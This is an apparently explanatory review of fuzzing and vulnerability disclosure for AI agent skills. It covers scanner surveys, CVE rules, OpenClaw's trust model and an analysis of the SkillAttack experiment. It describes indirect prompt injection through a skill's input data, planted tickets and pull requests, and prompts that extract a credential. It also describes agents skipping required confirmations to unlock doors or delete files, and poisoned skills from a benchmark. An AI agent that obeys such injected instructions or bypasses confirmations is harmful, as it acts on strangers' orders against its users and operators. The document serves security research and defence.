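# Fuzzing and vulnerability disclosure for AI agent skills: finding exploitable flaws in harmless third-party code

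## Agent skills, fuzzing and vulnerability disclosure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and call web services. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with a few small programs, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anyone can write a skill, and strangers can install it from public catalogues called registries. Some skills written without malicious intent contain mistakes that an outsider could exploit. Since 2026 researchers have searched for such mistakes with methods adapted from fuzzing, the practice of running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. They then have to report the mistakes to someone who can fix them. Software security has established routines for both tasks, but those routines were designed for code, and a skill is mostly prose.

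### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the skill format in October 2025, and the company published it as an open standard that December. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in any form. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional.

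An invented skill for a small library could consist of SKILL.md, a script that finds overdue loans in a spreadsheet, and a page on the library's usual wording. The main file would look like this:

```
---
name: overdue-notices
description: Drafts reminder letters for overdue library books. Use when
  the user asks who has books overdue or wants reminders written.
---
1. Run scripts/find_overdue.py on the loans spreadsheet.
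2. Read references/wording.md for the library's usual phrasing.
3. Draft one letter per borrower and save the drafts in a folder.
4. Do not send anything. The librarian sends the letters.
```

The agent loads skills in stages. When it starts, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). If the librarian then asks who still has the library's books, the model compares the request with these descriptions, decides that this skill fits, and reads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens the other files only when a step requires them. The format has no fixed trigger word, so the model has to judge which skill fits a request. Anthropic explains that the agent can also run a bundled script without first reading its code, which saves space in the model's working memory.

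*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the script runs with the agent's permissions. These are often the user's own, so if the agent can open the librarian's files and mail, anything the skill runs can too. The specification has no required field that limits what a skill may access. It has an optional field for tools, but this lists tools the agent may run with advance approval, and support for it is experimental. Step 4 above is therefore a sentence in a text file, and unless the software around the model asks the librarian before sending mail, the only safeguard is that sentence and how the model interprets it.

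### Registries, malicious skills and latent flaws

ClawHub is one of the large registries and serves OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) counted 67,453 public skills with a completed security verdict in a snapshot they took on 31 May 2026. A publisher either links to a source repository or uploads the skill's folder. Automatic scanners examine the skill, and a language model gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious based on their output and information about the skill's origin. By contrast, the two catalogues that Liu and colleagues studied, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, gathered skills from public repositories with no mandatory security review.

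Some skills are malware. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research, which found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub and later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. A malicious version of the library skill might secretly copy the borrowers' addresses to its author's server.

A latent flaw is an exploitable weakness in a skill whose author meant no harm. Suppose the library's spreadsheet has a remarks column that borrowers fill in through a web form. To help borrowers who want their letters sent to a relative, the author adds a step telling the agent to follow whatever the remarks request. Anyone with a library card can now give instructions to the librarian's agent. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone places hostile instructions in content that an agent reads during its work.

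A registry can delete a skill written to steal, but a careless skill needs repair because users depend on it and its author would probably like to know about the flaw. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Koc and colleagues describe a remote-control skill for Roku TV devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that the registry had marked suspicious. They judged its purpose genuine, but it contained poorly disclosed channels that could receive commands without clear access control.

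### What the first large survey counted

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces. They removed duplicates, dead links, near-empty files and skills in languages other than English, then analysed the remaining 31,132. Their tool, SkillScan, first used fixed patterns and ready-made classifiers to find suspicious code and phrases, which produced 12,847 candidates. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then assessed each candidate. After both steps, SkillScan flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those analysed.

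About half of that widely cited percentage (12.8% of all skills) consists of skills with only low-severity patterns, such as a script that does not fix which version of a library it downloads. Another 8.1% of skills reached medium severity and 5.2% reached high severity. High severity is weaker evidence of malice than Liu and colleagues suggest, because they assigned severity to patterns in advance, and one high-severity pattern is access to credentials. The real example they print is a function that looks up an access token in the user's home directory, which is ordinary for a script that signs in to a service. When they manually reviewed the 87 skills they ranked as most dangerous, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

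A flag from a scanner does not show that anyone can exploit the skill. An outsider must be able to get text or data to the weak spot, and the agent must then act on it in a way that gives the outsider something they have no right to. SkillScan tests neither condition. Its precision of 86.7% measures agreement with researchers who labelled 200 skills by reading them. Liu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether they ran any skills. In their ethics statement, they write that the analysis was purely static and that they did not test exploitability. In an appendix, they report running 25 skills in isolated containers, where 18 behaved as predicted, 4 gave unclear results and 3 were false alarms. Even if the appendix is right, they picked those 25 from the high-severity cases in which the classifier was most confident, so the results are weak evidence about the other flags.

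Scanners also disagree with one another. On ClawHub, Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal (a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines), a pattern-based code checker, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it claims. Of the skills, 52.8% were flagged by at least one tool and 0.69% (468 skills) by all three. Much of the gap arises because the tools inspect different things, and Koc and colleagues call a positive result "evidence to weigh, not a confirmed finding".

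The count is much lower when someone has to confirm each flaw. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) scanned 1,587 skills from 75 GitHub repositories and had three outside analysts check the results against the source files. This left 41 distinct vulnerabilities, and the researchers built a working demonstration of each. In 21 of them, injected content could control the code or commands that the skill ran; in another 8, an attacker could bypass a required approval. The sample and definitions differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the gap between one skill in four and 41 flaws in 1,587 skills does not measure SkillScan's error rate. Still, anyone who quotes a prevalence figure for vulnerable skills should say whether it counts flaws that a scanner reported or flaws that someone confirmed.

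### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing starts from the other end. It runs the target, and each failure that it reports comes with the input that caused it.

To test a program that opens image files, a fuzzer needs some *starting inputs*, usually called seeds, and a few ordinary images will do. *Mutation* turns these into new inputs by flipping bits, deleting part of a file or splicing two files together. *Execution* means running the program on each new file, often thousands of times a second. The fuzzer records *feedback* from each run and uses it to choose what to try next. An *oracle* decides whether the run was a failure. For this kind of target, the oracle takes almost no work to build because the operating system reports crashes. Developers can also build the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not. The fuzzer repeats this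 cycle for hours or months.

A black-box fuzzer works without feedback. Most modern fuzzers are grey-box, which means they add light instrumentation to the program and record coverage, a measure of which parts of the code an input has exercised. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is that the fuzzer adds a mutated input to the seeds if it reaches a branch in the code that no earlier input reached, even if the input triggered no failure.

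Coverage feedback lets a fuzzer keep partial progress. Suppose the image program has a bug in how it handles colour tables, and a file reaches that code only after passing a check on its header and another on its size. A black-box fuzzer working from poor seeds has to pass both checks and trigger the bug with a single lucky file. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file that passes the header check and mutates it, so it needs luck with only one step at a time and usually finds the bug sooner. It still needs an oracle to detect misbehaviour, which coverage doesn't measure. With a poor oracle, a fuzzer will miss bugs even if its coverage is excellent.

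### From random characters to OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing and its name go back to Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. During a thunderstorm, noise on his telephone line added stray characters to the commands he was typing, and the programs receiving them kept crashing. In 1990 he, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So published *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They fed random characters to nearly 90 standard programs and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of those they tested on each version of Unix. They used no feedback, and their oracle was whether the program had crashed or stopped responding.

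Several researchers tried using code coverage to guide fuzzing in the following decades. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made this common practice. It was fast and needed very little setup.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run fuzzers continuously, for free, on widely used open-source projects. After five months, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported 47 projects and more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. The latest totals in Google's *OSS-Fuzz* documentation, as of May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the service's false positive rate near zero. They work for Google, but the figure is plausible because a reproducible crash is strong evidence of a bug. It doesn't show that an attacker can exploit the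 bug, however, and only some of the bugs count as vulnerabilities.

Language models have since begun to find bugs themselves. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, which uses a language model to review new code, found 45. A quarter of the specific bugs overlapped. Dedicated experiments put the potential overlap nearer 60%, which still leaves many bugs that only one approach would catch, and Groß recommends using both. Both systems were searching conventional code, whereas the target in testing an agent skill includes a language model.

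### How a finder reports a flaw

Publishing a vulnerability as soon as it is found warns users but also helps attackers. Keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline passes.

The *finder* may be a researcher, a company or an automated service. The *maintainer* is the person or group that can change the software. A *coordinator* steps in when the finder cannot reach the maintainer, when the two disagree, or when one flaw affects many products. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The procedure exists to protect *users*, who come last in the chain and are safe only after they install the fix.

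A report normally follows this course:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. The finder sends this through a private channel, such as a security address that the project has published.
3. The maintainer acknowledges the report, reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Security staff call this triage.
4. The maintainer prepares a fix, and the finder may check it.
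5. An authorised body, sometimes the software's own maker, assigns a CVE identifier.
6. The maintainer releases the fix with a public advisory, and users update. The finder may then publish the details.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw a number, so that advisories and security tools can refer to the same flaw. The number doesn't indicate severity, and many flaws never get one because somebody has to request it. A disclosure deadline, after which the finder may publish the flaw, keeps a slow maintainer from delaying publication indefinitely. Google's Project Zero made 90 days a familiar limit, while the CERT Coordination Center has traditionally allowed 45. Finders often allow more time when a fix is close, and less when attackers are already using the flaw.

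When it goes smoothly, all this takes weeks. SC Media covered a memory error that Google's AI-assisted fuzzing found in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Google reported the error, CVE-2024-9143, in September 2024, and the OpenSSL project fixed it in October.

The first and third steps have lately come under strain. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning with the company's models, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Projects that enrol in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* can receive reports without waiting for that review, which moves the checking to the maintainers. One project that enrolled was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first message it received,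 which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, with material for reproducing them and in many cases a suggested patch. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did the checking themselves and cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

All of these routines rely on a target that responds the same way to the same input, fails in a way a machine can recognise, and has a maintainer who can change the faulty part. The library skill is a poor fit. Its inputs are sentences, and flipping bits in a sentence mostly produces nonsense. The same request can lead the agent to different actions on different days. If the agent sends a letter that it should only have drafted, nothing crashes, and the code that ran may be the same as in a correct run. The fault might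 lie in the author's wording, the model's reading of it, or the software that let the letter go out, and a different party maintains each. Which parts of fuzzing and disclosure still work when the target is a language model reading instructions?

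## Deciding who the attacker is and what counts as a flaw

With the image program, the attacker is clearly the person who sends the file. If someone else opens it and the program runs the sender's code, the sender gains control of a computer they couldn't reach before. With a skill, it is less clear who supplies the hostile input, or whether anyone does, and the input may only achieve what that person could have done anyway. Security researchers record such assumptions in a threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they control and what the defender wants to protect. Studies of latent flaws in skills use four different threat models, and the same agent run can count as a serious vulnerability under one and ordinary use under another.

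### Four answers to who attacks

*SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write any prompt to the agent but cannot change the skill, the agent's standing instructions or the software that runs it. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out or attempts any of eight kinds of harm, including leaking data, destroying data and running malware. The paper does not specify whose computer the agent runs on, which determines whether the attacker gains anything. A librarian who prompts her own agent to delete the loans spreadsheet gains nothing, because she could delete it herself. But if the library lets the same agent answer borrowers on its website, a borrower who gets it to delete the spreadsheet has used the librarian's permissions to destroy records that borrowers cannot change themselves.

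In their worked example, a skill for posting job listings has a credential, a key that identifies a program to an online service, written into one of its scripts. After two failed rounds, a third prompt led the agent to read the scripts and reveal the key. But the skill was one of the 100 most popular on ClawHub, and anyone can download a public skill and open its files. If the author meant the key to stay secret, publishing the skill had already exposed it, and prompting an agent added nothing to that exposure.

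An outsider who cannot talk to the agent may still reach it through what it reads, as with the borrowers' remarks in the library's spreadsheet. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested this on five skills by putting hostile text into the tickets, web pages and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the skills are meant to process. One skill ran code that arrived with a pull request, so anyone able to propose a change could run code with the permissions of the developer reviewing it. The attacker clearly gains from this, and the harm falls on a user who did nothing unusual.

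Yet the formal threat model in the same paper describes a different attacker, one who publishes, alters or compromises the skill itself before the user installs it. It leaves out exploitation after installation, which the five live tests demonstrate. This difference affects how to read the paper's other findings. Three reviewers checked 100 of the flaws the tool reported in real skills and left 16 unconfirmed, mostly because the reported flaw depended on an attacker controlling some input, dependency or later step, and nothing in the skill established that control.

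*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assumes no attacker, only an honest user and a correctly working agent, and treats the safety rules written in a skill as its security contract. Its tool, SEFZ, looks for ordinary requests that lead the agent to break one of those rules. In one example, a smart-home skill requires the agent to always confirm before it locks or unlocks a door. The user asks the agent to unlock the front door, and it does so without confirming. The skill's confirmation step waits for typed input and fails silently when an agent runs the command, and the skill also offers a general command that bypasses the check.

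Nobody gains from this, and the harm is smaller than it first appears, because the user asked the agent to unlock the door. The same is true of their example of an agent that deletes a document on request without the confirmation the skill requires. The user loses the chance to catch a mistake, such as the agent choosing the wrong document. The missing confirmation matters more if someone later injects an instruction to unlock the door, since it might have been the only safeguard. A test without an attacker can therefore find a missing defence, but it doesn't show that an outsider has enough access to benefit.

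Li and colleagues also allow an honest request to include claims that the agent cannot check, such as that the matter is urgent or that a manager has approved it. They exclude text written to look like the agent's own instructions. This rule is workable for generating test inputs, but it cannot separate honest users from dishonest ones. There is no attacker if the manager did approve, but if the user is lying to a company's agent, the same sentence is an attack of the kind that Duan and colleagues study. The skill's own text also sets the standard for what counts as a flaw, which is a problem because a skill with no safety rules has none to break. An author could therefore get a clean result by deleting the line about confirmation.

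The remaining position, which underlies a tool called SkillFuzz, is that skills that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the librarian adds a second skill that sends whatever is in the drafts folder at the end of each day. The first skill still only drafts letters, but reminders now go out before she has read them, and a borrower who returned a book that morning receives an angry letter. Again nobody gains, but an outsider could gain if they were able to influence what one skill passes to the next. Li and colleagues give an example within a single skill, in which an agent lets an outside collaborator edit a document and then publishes it. Each step is allowed, but together they let the collaborator change what the public reads, which nobody had decided to permit.

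### The CVE Program's definition

The organisations that assign CVE identifiers follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability (whether data stays private, correct and accessible). The second covers conditions or behaviour that permit "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the two parts, so the definition leaves open whether a flaw must satisfy both.

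Applied to the four positions, with the prompter's case split according to who owns the agent, the two halves give different results:

| Position | Can someone exploit a weakness? | Does the behaviour violate a security policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker prompts their own agent | No, they gain no access | Hardly, since the owner sets the policy |
| The attacker prompts someone else's agent | Yes, if they obtain more than the operator meant to allow | Yes |
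| The attacker controls content that the skill reads | Yes, if the agent acts on it | Yes, usually the unwritten rule that strangers do not give orders |
| An honest user makes an ordinary request | An ordinary request alone cannot show this | Yes, a rule written in the skill |
| Harmless skills interfere | Only if an outsider can bring the combination about | Possibly, but in which skill? |

Other parts of the CVE Program's rules give some support for counting a flaw as a vulnerability when there is no attacker. They say a vulnerability should have a security impact, such as more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, or another violation of security policy. Breaking a written confirmation rule could qualify as the last of these. Other authorities define vulnerabilities more broadly. One definition listed by NIST, the US standards institute, includes any flaw that "could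 lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity, or availability", and another, reproduced by the coordination centre CERT/CC, covers a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. It is therefore reasonable to call SEFZ's findings vulnerabilities, but Li and colleagues also call 26 of them "exploitable", which is harder to justify because their threat model does not include an attacker.

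Skills that interfere with each other fit the CVE system less well. Under CVE rules, a record must name at least one affected product, and conditions that cause a flaw only in combination should count as one vulnerability. In the library, the drafting skill and the sending skill each work as described. Either skill's author could add a safeguard, but neither could have tested their skill against every other skill a user might install.

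The rules also bar treating general-purpose code written to do harm as a vulnerability, though a legitimate product that someone has tampered with may count as one. A CVE identifier can therefore go to a carelessly written skill but not to one written to steal. Mecca and colleagues' formal threat model includes an attacker who publishes a malicious skill, and that case falls outside the definition. The planted tickets and pull requests in their live tests fit the definition well.

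Another rule helps separate flaws in the skill from failures of the model. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. A model's tendency to refuse suspicious requests seems to be such a technique. If so, merely getting a model to drop a refusal would not normally count, but a skill that passes a stranger's text straight into a command would still be flawed, however often the model detects the problem.

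The other rule concerns products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product. If there is a secure way to use that other product, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE identifier. If there isn't, they all share one. Much of the dispute over prompt injection is about which case applies. If a skill can be written to let an agent read strangers' text safely, then every skill that fails to do so has its own flaw. If no skill can, reports about different skills all describe one flaw in the agent or the model. Mecca and colleagues' tests offer some evidence for blaming the skills, because changing only the skill stopped every successful attack on two of the five, though some attacks on two others still worked.

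The CVE Program tells assigners to err towards giving a number when in doubt, and they may not refuse solely because the technology is artificial intelligence. The catalogue's threshold for accepting a report is therefore lower than that of many of the projects that receive the reports.

### OpenClaw's trust boundary

OpenClaw documents in unusual detail who it treats as an attacker and what it counts as a flaw. Its agents receive messages through a gateway, a central process that checks who is calling and applies the rules on what agents may do. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as it stood in September 2026, each gateway has one trust boundary, the line between what a party may do and what it may not. A single operator, or a team whose members trust one another, is inside that boundary. Anyone who can message an agent that has tools shares its authority to use them. By default, an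 agent running outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can read the transcripts of other users' sessions on the same gateway. OpenClaw does not regard this as a vulnerability, and tells people who distrust each other to run separate gateways.

The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* treats the model as untrusted and tells readers to assume that injected text can manipulate the agent. Protection therefore has to come from outside the model, through control of the host computer and its settings, authentication, rules on tools, sandboxing and approval of commands. Prompt injection is out of scope unless it gets past one of these protections, and the September document repeats this exclusion.

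OpenClaw also lists types of report that it commonly receives and closes without changing any code. One presents an authorised user's own action as an attack, such as the owner telling the agent to export a session to a file anywhere they choose on the computer. Another shows only that a malicious plugin can do damage after a trusted operator has installed it. The project does accept reports of a broken security boundary. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), for example, describes a flaw, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let a command skip the approval step.

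OpenClaw requires a full report to include a title, a severity assessment, the impact, the affected component, steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration of the impact, details of the environment, and advice on a fix. For the fastest handling, the finder should also identify the exact file, function and lines, show that the attack works on the latest version, tie the impact to a documented trust boundary, and explain why none of the exclusions applies. OpenClaw says it asks for this much because of the volume of AI-generated scanner findings. These requirements suit ordinary code better than skills, because a badly worded instruction has a file and a line but no function, and a demonstration may not work twice.

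On its separate trust page, in a version from May 2026, OpenClaw says that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists skills distributed through ClawHub among the things covered. This is compatible with the policy's exclusions if the trust page is read as a list of components and the policy as a list of acceptable claims. Even on that reading, the finder of a latent flaw has a problem. The library skill's instruction to obey borrowers' remarks is in a covered component, but the attack it permits is the kind of prompt injection that the policy excludes.

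### When a prompt crosses the boundary

The case for the narrow rule is strong when the prompter owns the machine. The owner can already read the files, run the commands and send the mail, so a vulnerability report that she persuaded her own agent to do these things gives a maintainer nothing to fix. The rule also fits OpenClaw's account of most agent failures, in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". OpenClaw advises operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and only then to consider the model. If nobody can make a model immune to persuasion, a maintainer's time is better spent limiting what a persuaded model can reach.

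None of this applies when the agent answers strangers, or when a company runs it as a hosted service and customers type the prompts. Customers have no other way to reach the server's files, so any file they obtain through the agent is a real gain, and those harmed may include the operator and other customers. A shared workplace channel is an intermediate case. Colleagues may trust one another with some information but not with salaries, and an agent that can open the salary spreadsheet for one of them can open it for all of them. OpenClaw uses a shared Slack workspace as its example and accepts that everyone who can message the agent can steer it within its permissions.

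The project does take steps to keep strangers out. According to its *Security* page, OpenClaw replies to unknown senders on most chat channels with a pairing code instead of processing their messages, and group chats generally need the operator's prior permission. A few workplace channels admit every member of the workspace by default. An operator who opens an agent to the public has usually chosen to go against the documentation's advice, and the policy excludes such uses. Holding the operator responsible seems fair when the operator is a company with security staff, but it is a lot to ask of a small library.

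Controls on who may message the agent also don't prevent indirect prompt injection, since the borrower who fills in the remarks column never contacts the agent. By default, OpenClaw lets agents run commands on the host computer without asking for approval, which it describes as intentional in the September document. Sandboxing is also off by default in the June policy. An instruction planted in a ticket can therefore lead to a harmful command without defeating an approval step or a sandbox, which makes it prompt injection alone and so out of scope. On a more carefully configured installation, the same attack would either fail or bypass those protections, and a bypass would be a reportable vulnerability, so the exclusion applies most readily to the installations with the least protection.

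It is arguable whether such defaults are themselves flaws. Under the CVE rules, assigners should treat a default that enables direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but they may make an exception for one that is consistently documented and widely known. OpenClaw's documentation is extensive but not obviously consistent. According to the trust page from May, commands are denied by default unless they are on an approved list. Either the default changed or one of the pages was wrong, so a finder needs to record the version and settings along with the result.

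Critics of narrow scope rules can point to harms for which no one takes responsibility, even though each party's position is defensible on its own. OpenClaw excludes exposed credentials that belong to third parties, such as those in the job-listing skill, unless the finder shows an effect on OpenClaw itself. In the case of the borrowers' remarks, OpenClaw can blame the skill's author, and the author can say that the agent should not have obeyed a stranger, while the librarian, who followed the instructions, is left with the consequences.

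The CVE definition partly resolves this problem because it covers weaknesses in a product, and the skill can be that product. The skill is vulnerable because its author wrote a step that gives borrowers authority they should not have, even if OpenClaw is right that the remarks attack reveals no flaw in OpenClaw. A finder can also dispute a refusal to assign a CVE identifier, so a closed report does not settle the matter. But an identifier does not fix the skill, and the author of a free skill may have no security address and no obligation to answer.

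## Searching with hostile prompts: the SkillAttack experiment

An attacker who can only type prompts is easy to simulate, because the researcher varies only the prompt and leaves the skill and the agent's settings unchanged. Duan and colleagues designed SkillAttack, published in April 2026, to simulate this attacker. It follows the fuzzing loop, but language models mostly replace the mutation rules and crash reports used to fuzz an image program.

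### How the search works

SkillAttack begins with an audit. Duan and colleagues use A.I.G, an open-source security tool from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, to scan the skill's instructions and code and list weak points, each with the kind of harm it might allow. In the library skill, a good audit would list the step that tells the agent to follow whatever borrowers write in the remarks column.

The search pursues at most five weak points per skill, each separately. For each one, a second model, the attacker, proposes a path, which is the series of actions the agent would have to take for the harm to occur, such as opening a particular file and then passing on its contents. The attacker then writes a prompt meant to make the agent follow that path.

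An agent with the skill installed receives the prompt inside a sandbox. SkillAttack saves any files the agent produces and the execution trace, a record of the agent's tool calls and their results. A judge, also a language model, compares this record with the intended path and decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacker model receives a description of where the run departed from the path, then revises both the path and the prompt. SkillAttack gives up on a weak point after five rounds.

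SkillAttack therefore gives each agent at most 25 prompts per skill, far fewer inputs than an ordinary fuzzer tries. Each attempt takes a whole agent session plus further model calls to judge it and plan the next one, so the method depends on choosing each prompt well.

Like coverage in a fuzzer, the path gives SkillAttack feedback from a failed prompt by showing that the agent got partway. But unlike the branches that coverage measures, which exist in the program, the path is the attacker model's hypothesis about what the agent could be led to do. If it is wrong, the feedback will steer later prompts towards something the skill cannot do.

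### Poisoned skills and popular skills

Duan and colleagues ran the search on two very different collections. One consists of 71 poisoned skills from the *Skill-Inject* benchmark (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), made by planting 71 harmful instructions in 23 otherwise ordinary skills. Thirty of the instructions are obviously harmful, such as an order to delete the user's files, while the harm of the other 41 depends on context. For example, copying every edited document to an outside server is good practice if the user's employer runs that server for backups, but theft if a stranger runs it.

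The other collection is the 100 most popular skills on ClawHub, which the researchers did not alter. They tested both collections with ten models serving as the agent, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and GLM-5. The results are attack success rates, meaning the share of skills for which the judge accepted at least one attempt. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rate among the ten models:

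| Skills | One direct harmful prompt | Skill-Inject's own attack | SkillAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with an obviously harmful instruction | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.43 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| 41 with a context-dependent instruction | 0.00 to 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| 100 popular skills | 0.01 to 0.04 | does not apply | 0.09 to 0.26 |

Only the last row, for popular skills, concerns latent flaws. The first two show that a persistent prompter can usually trigger a planted instruction. Pooling the rows would be misleading because only 164 of the roughly 710 successes came from popular skills.

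The models also rank differently on the two collections. GLM-5 had the highest rate on popular skills, at 0.26, but one of the lowest on the obviously poisoned ones, at 0.77. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate on the obviously poisoned skills but was slightly below average on popular ones. Results on the poisoned skills would therefore be of little help in choosing a model for an agent that will run non-malicious skills.

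The harms differ too. On popular skills, leaked data and malware together made up more than 70% of successful attacks. On the context-dependent set, more than half of the successful attacks produced biased or manipulative output, which is a much vaguer harm and harder to call a security flaw.

The column for Skill-Inject's own attack shows much lower success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Schmotz and colleagues found. In their tests, the obviously harmful instructions succeeded in 46% of runs and the context-dependent ones in 52%, compared with 17% and 20% in the SkillAttack comparison. The two teams used different agent software and different judges, and their sets of test cases were not identical, so each result may be right for its own conditions. Still, some of SkillAttack's lead over Skill-Inject's attack comes from these lower rates.

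The two attacks also assume different victims. In Skill-Inject, an innocent user asks for ordinary work and the planted instruction has to take effect by itself, whereas in SkillAttack the user is the attacker and pushes the agent to do harm. So a higher success rate for SkillAttack doesn't make it a better test of what would happen to an innocent user.

We can't tell from the rates alone how many of the 100 popular skills have a flaw. GLM-5 failed on 26 of them, so the judge accepted an attack on at least 26 skills. The total stays at 26 if the other models failed only on those same skills, but it could be as high as 100 if they failed on different ones.

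### When the successes came

The ten rates on popular skills average 0.164. With 100 skills and ten models there were 1,000 pairings of a skill with a model, so SkillAttack succeeded on 164 of them. Duan and colleagues also published the share of successes that first came in each round. Together the two figures give a rough success rate for each round, counting only the pairings that had not yet failed:

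| Round | Share of all successes | Approximate successes | Pairings still unbroken at the start | Success rate in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 18 | 982 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 65 | 964 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 30.2% | 50 | 899 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 14 | 850 | 1.6% |

These figures are approximate, and not only because of rounding. None of the five published shares corresponds to a whole number of pairings out of 164. For example, one share is 10.8%, but 17 successes would be 10.4% and 18 would be 11.0%. The researchers probably counted rounds over a somewhat different set, perhaps one that treats each weak point separately. The jump in round three is far too large to be explained by this difference.

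The success rate more than triples between the second round and the third, which fits a search that learns from its failures. If the search only repeated itself, the rate would stay level if every attempt had the same chance, or fall if some skills were easier to attack than others, because the easy ones would drop out early. Duan and colleagues conclude that testing with a single round would miss most of the successful attacks. This is correct on their numbers, since even stopping after two rounds would have found only about 36 of the 164.

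An attacker model told to become more explicit with every round could produce a similar rise without seeing any results, so learning is not the only possible cause. The first round is also surprisingly weak. After auditing the skill, planning a path to each weak point and sending up to five tailored prompts, SkillAttack succeeds on about 1.8% of pairings, while a single direct prompt succeeds on 2.0%. The audit and planning seem to give no advantage in the first round, so any advantage SkillAttack has comes in later rounds.

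*SkillAtlas* (Tian, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, shows a different pattern. It describes a public library of attack records, most of it built around SkillAttack's output format, with 3,014 cases covering 233 skills and 18 models. Of these cases, 1,705 succeeded: 981 in the first round, 473 in the second and 251 in the third. Nearly all the unsuccessful cases seem to have run for three rounds, because the library holds 6,589 attempts and there would be 6,607 if all of them had. If so, about 33% of attempts succeeded in the first round, 23% in the second and 16% in the third.

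Repetition alone would produce that steady fall if some targets were easier than others. The attacker model could still be learning, because the loss of the easy targets could hide an improvement in its prompts. Tian and colleagues stress that 42.5% of the successful cases succeeded only after a failed first round. They credit the feedback, from which the attacker model can learn where a script is or which program is missing. But repeated attempts would produce some late successes even without feedback.

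The library contains only security findings that a contributor submitted and a reviewer approved, so it leaves out an unknown number of searches that nobody thought worth submitting. Its overall success rate of 57% is therefore not an update of SkillAttack's 16%. The cases are useful for studying how attacks unfold, but not for estimating how often a typical skill has a flaw.

### One prompt against 25

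On honest skills, SkillAttack scored 0.09 to 0.26, while a direct harmful prompt scored at most 0.04. However, SkillAttack had up to 25 attempts at each skill, compared with one for the direct prompt. Since a model can respond differently each time, some of the gap must come from the extra attempts.

Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

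1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The direct prompt's average success rate on popular skills was 2%. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 25, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Nine attempts would give 16.6%, just above SkillAttack's average.

Forty percent is a ceiling because it assumes that every skill is equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that a direct prompt always worked on two skills in a hundred and never worked on the other 98. The average for one attempt would still be 2%, but the figure for 25 attempts would also be 2%, because repetition wouldn't help. The real figure for 25 direct prompts is between 2% and 40%. SkillAttack's 16.4% falls within that range, so these results don't show whether it would beat a program that simply repeated direct prompts.

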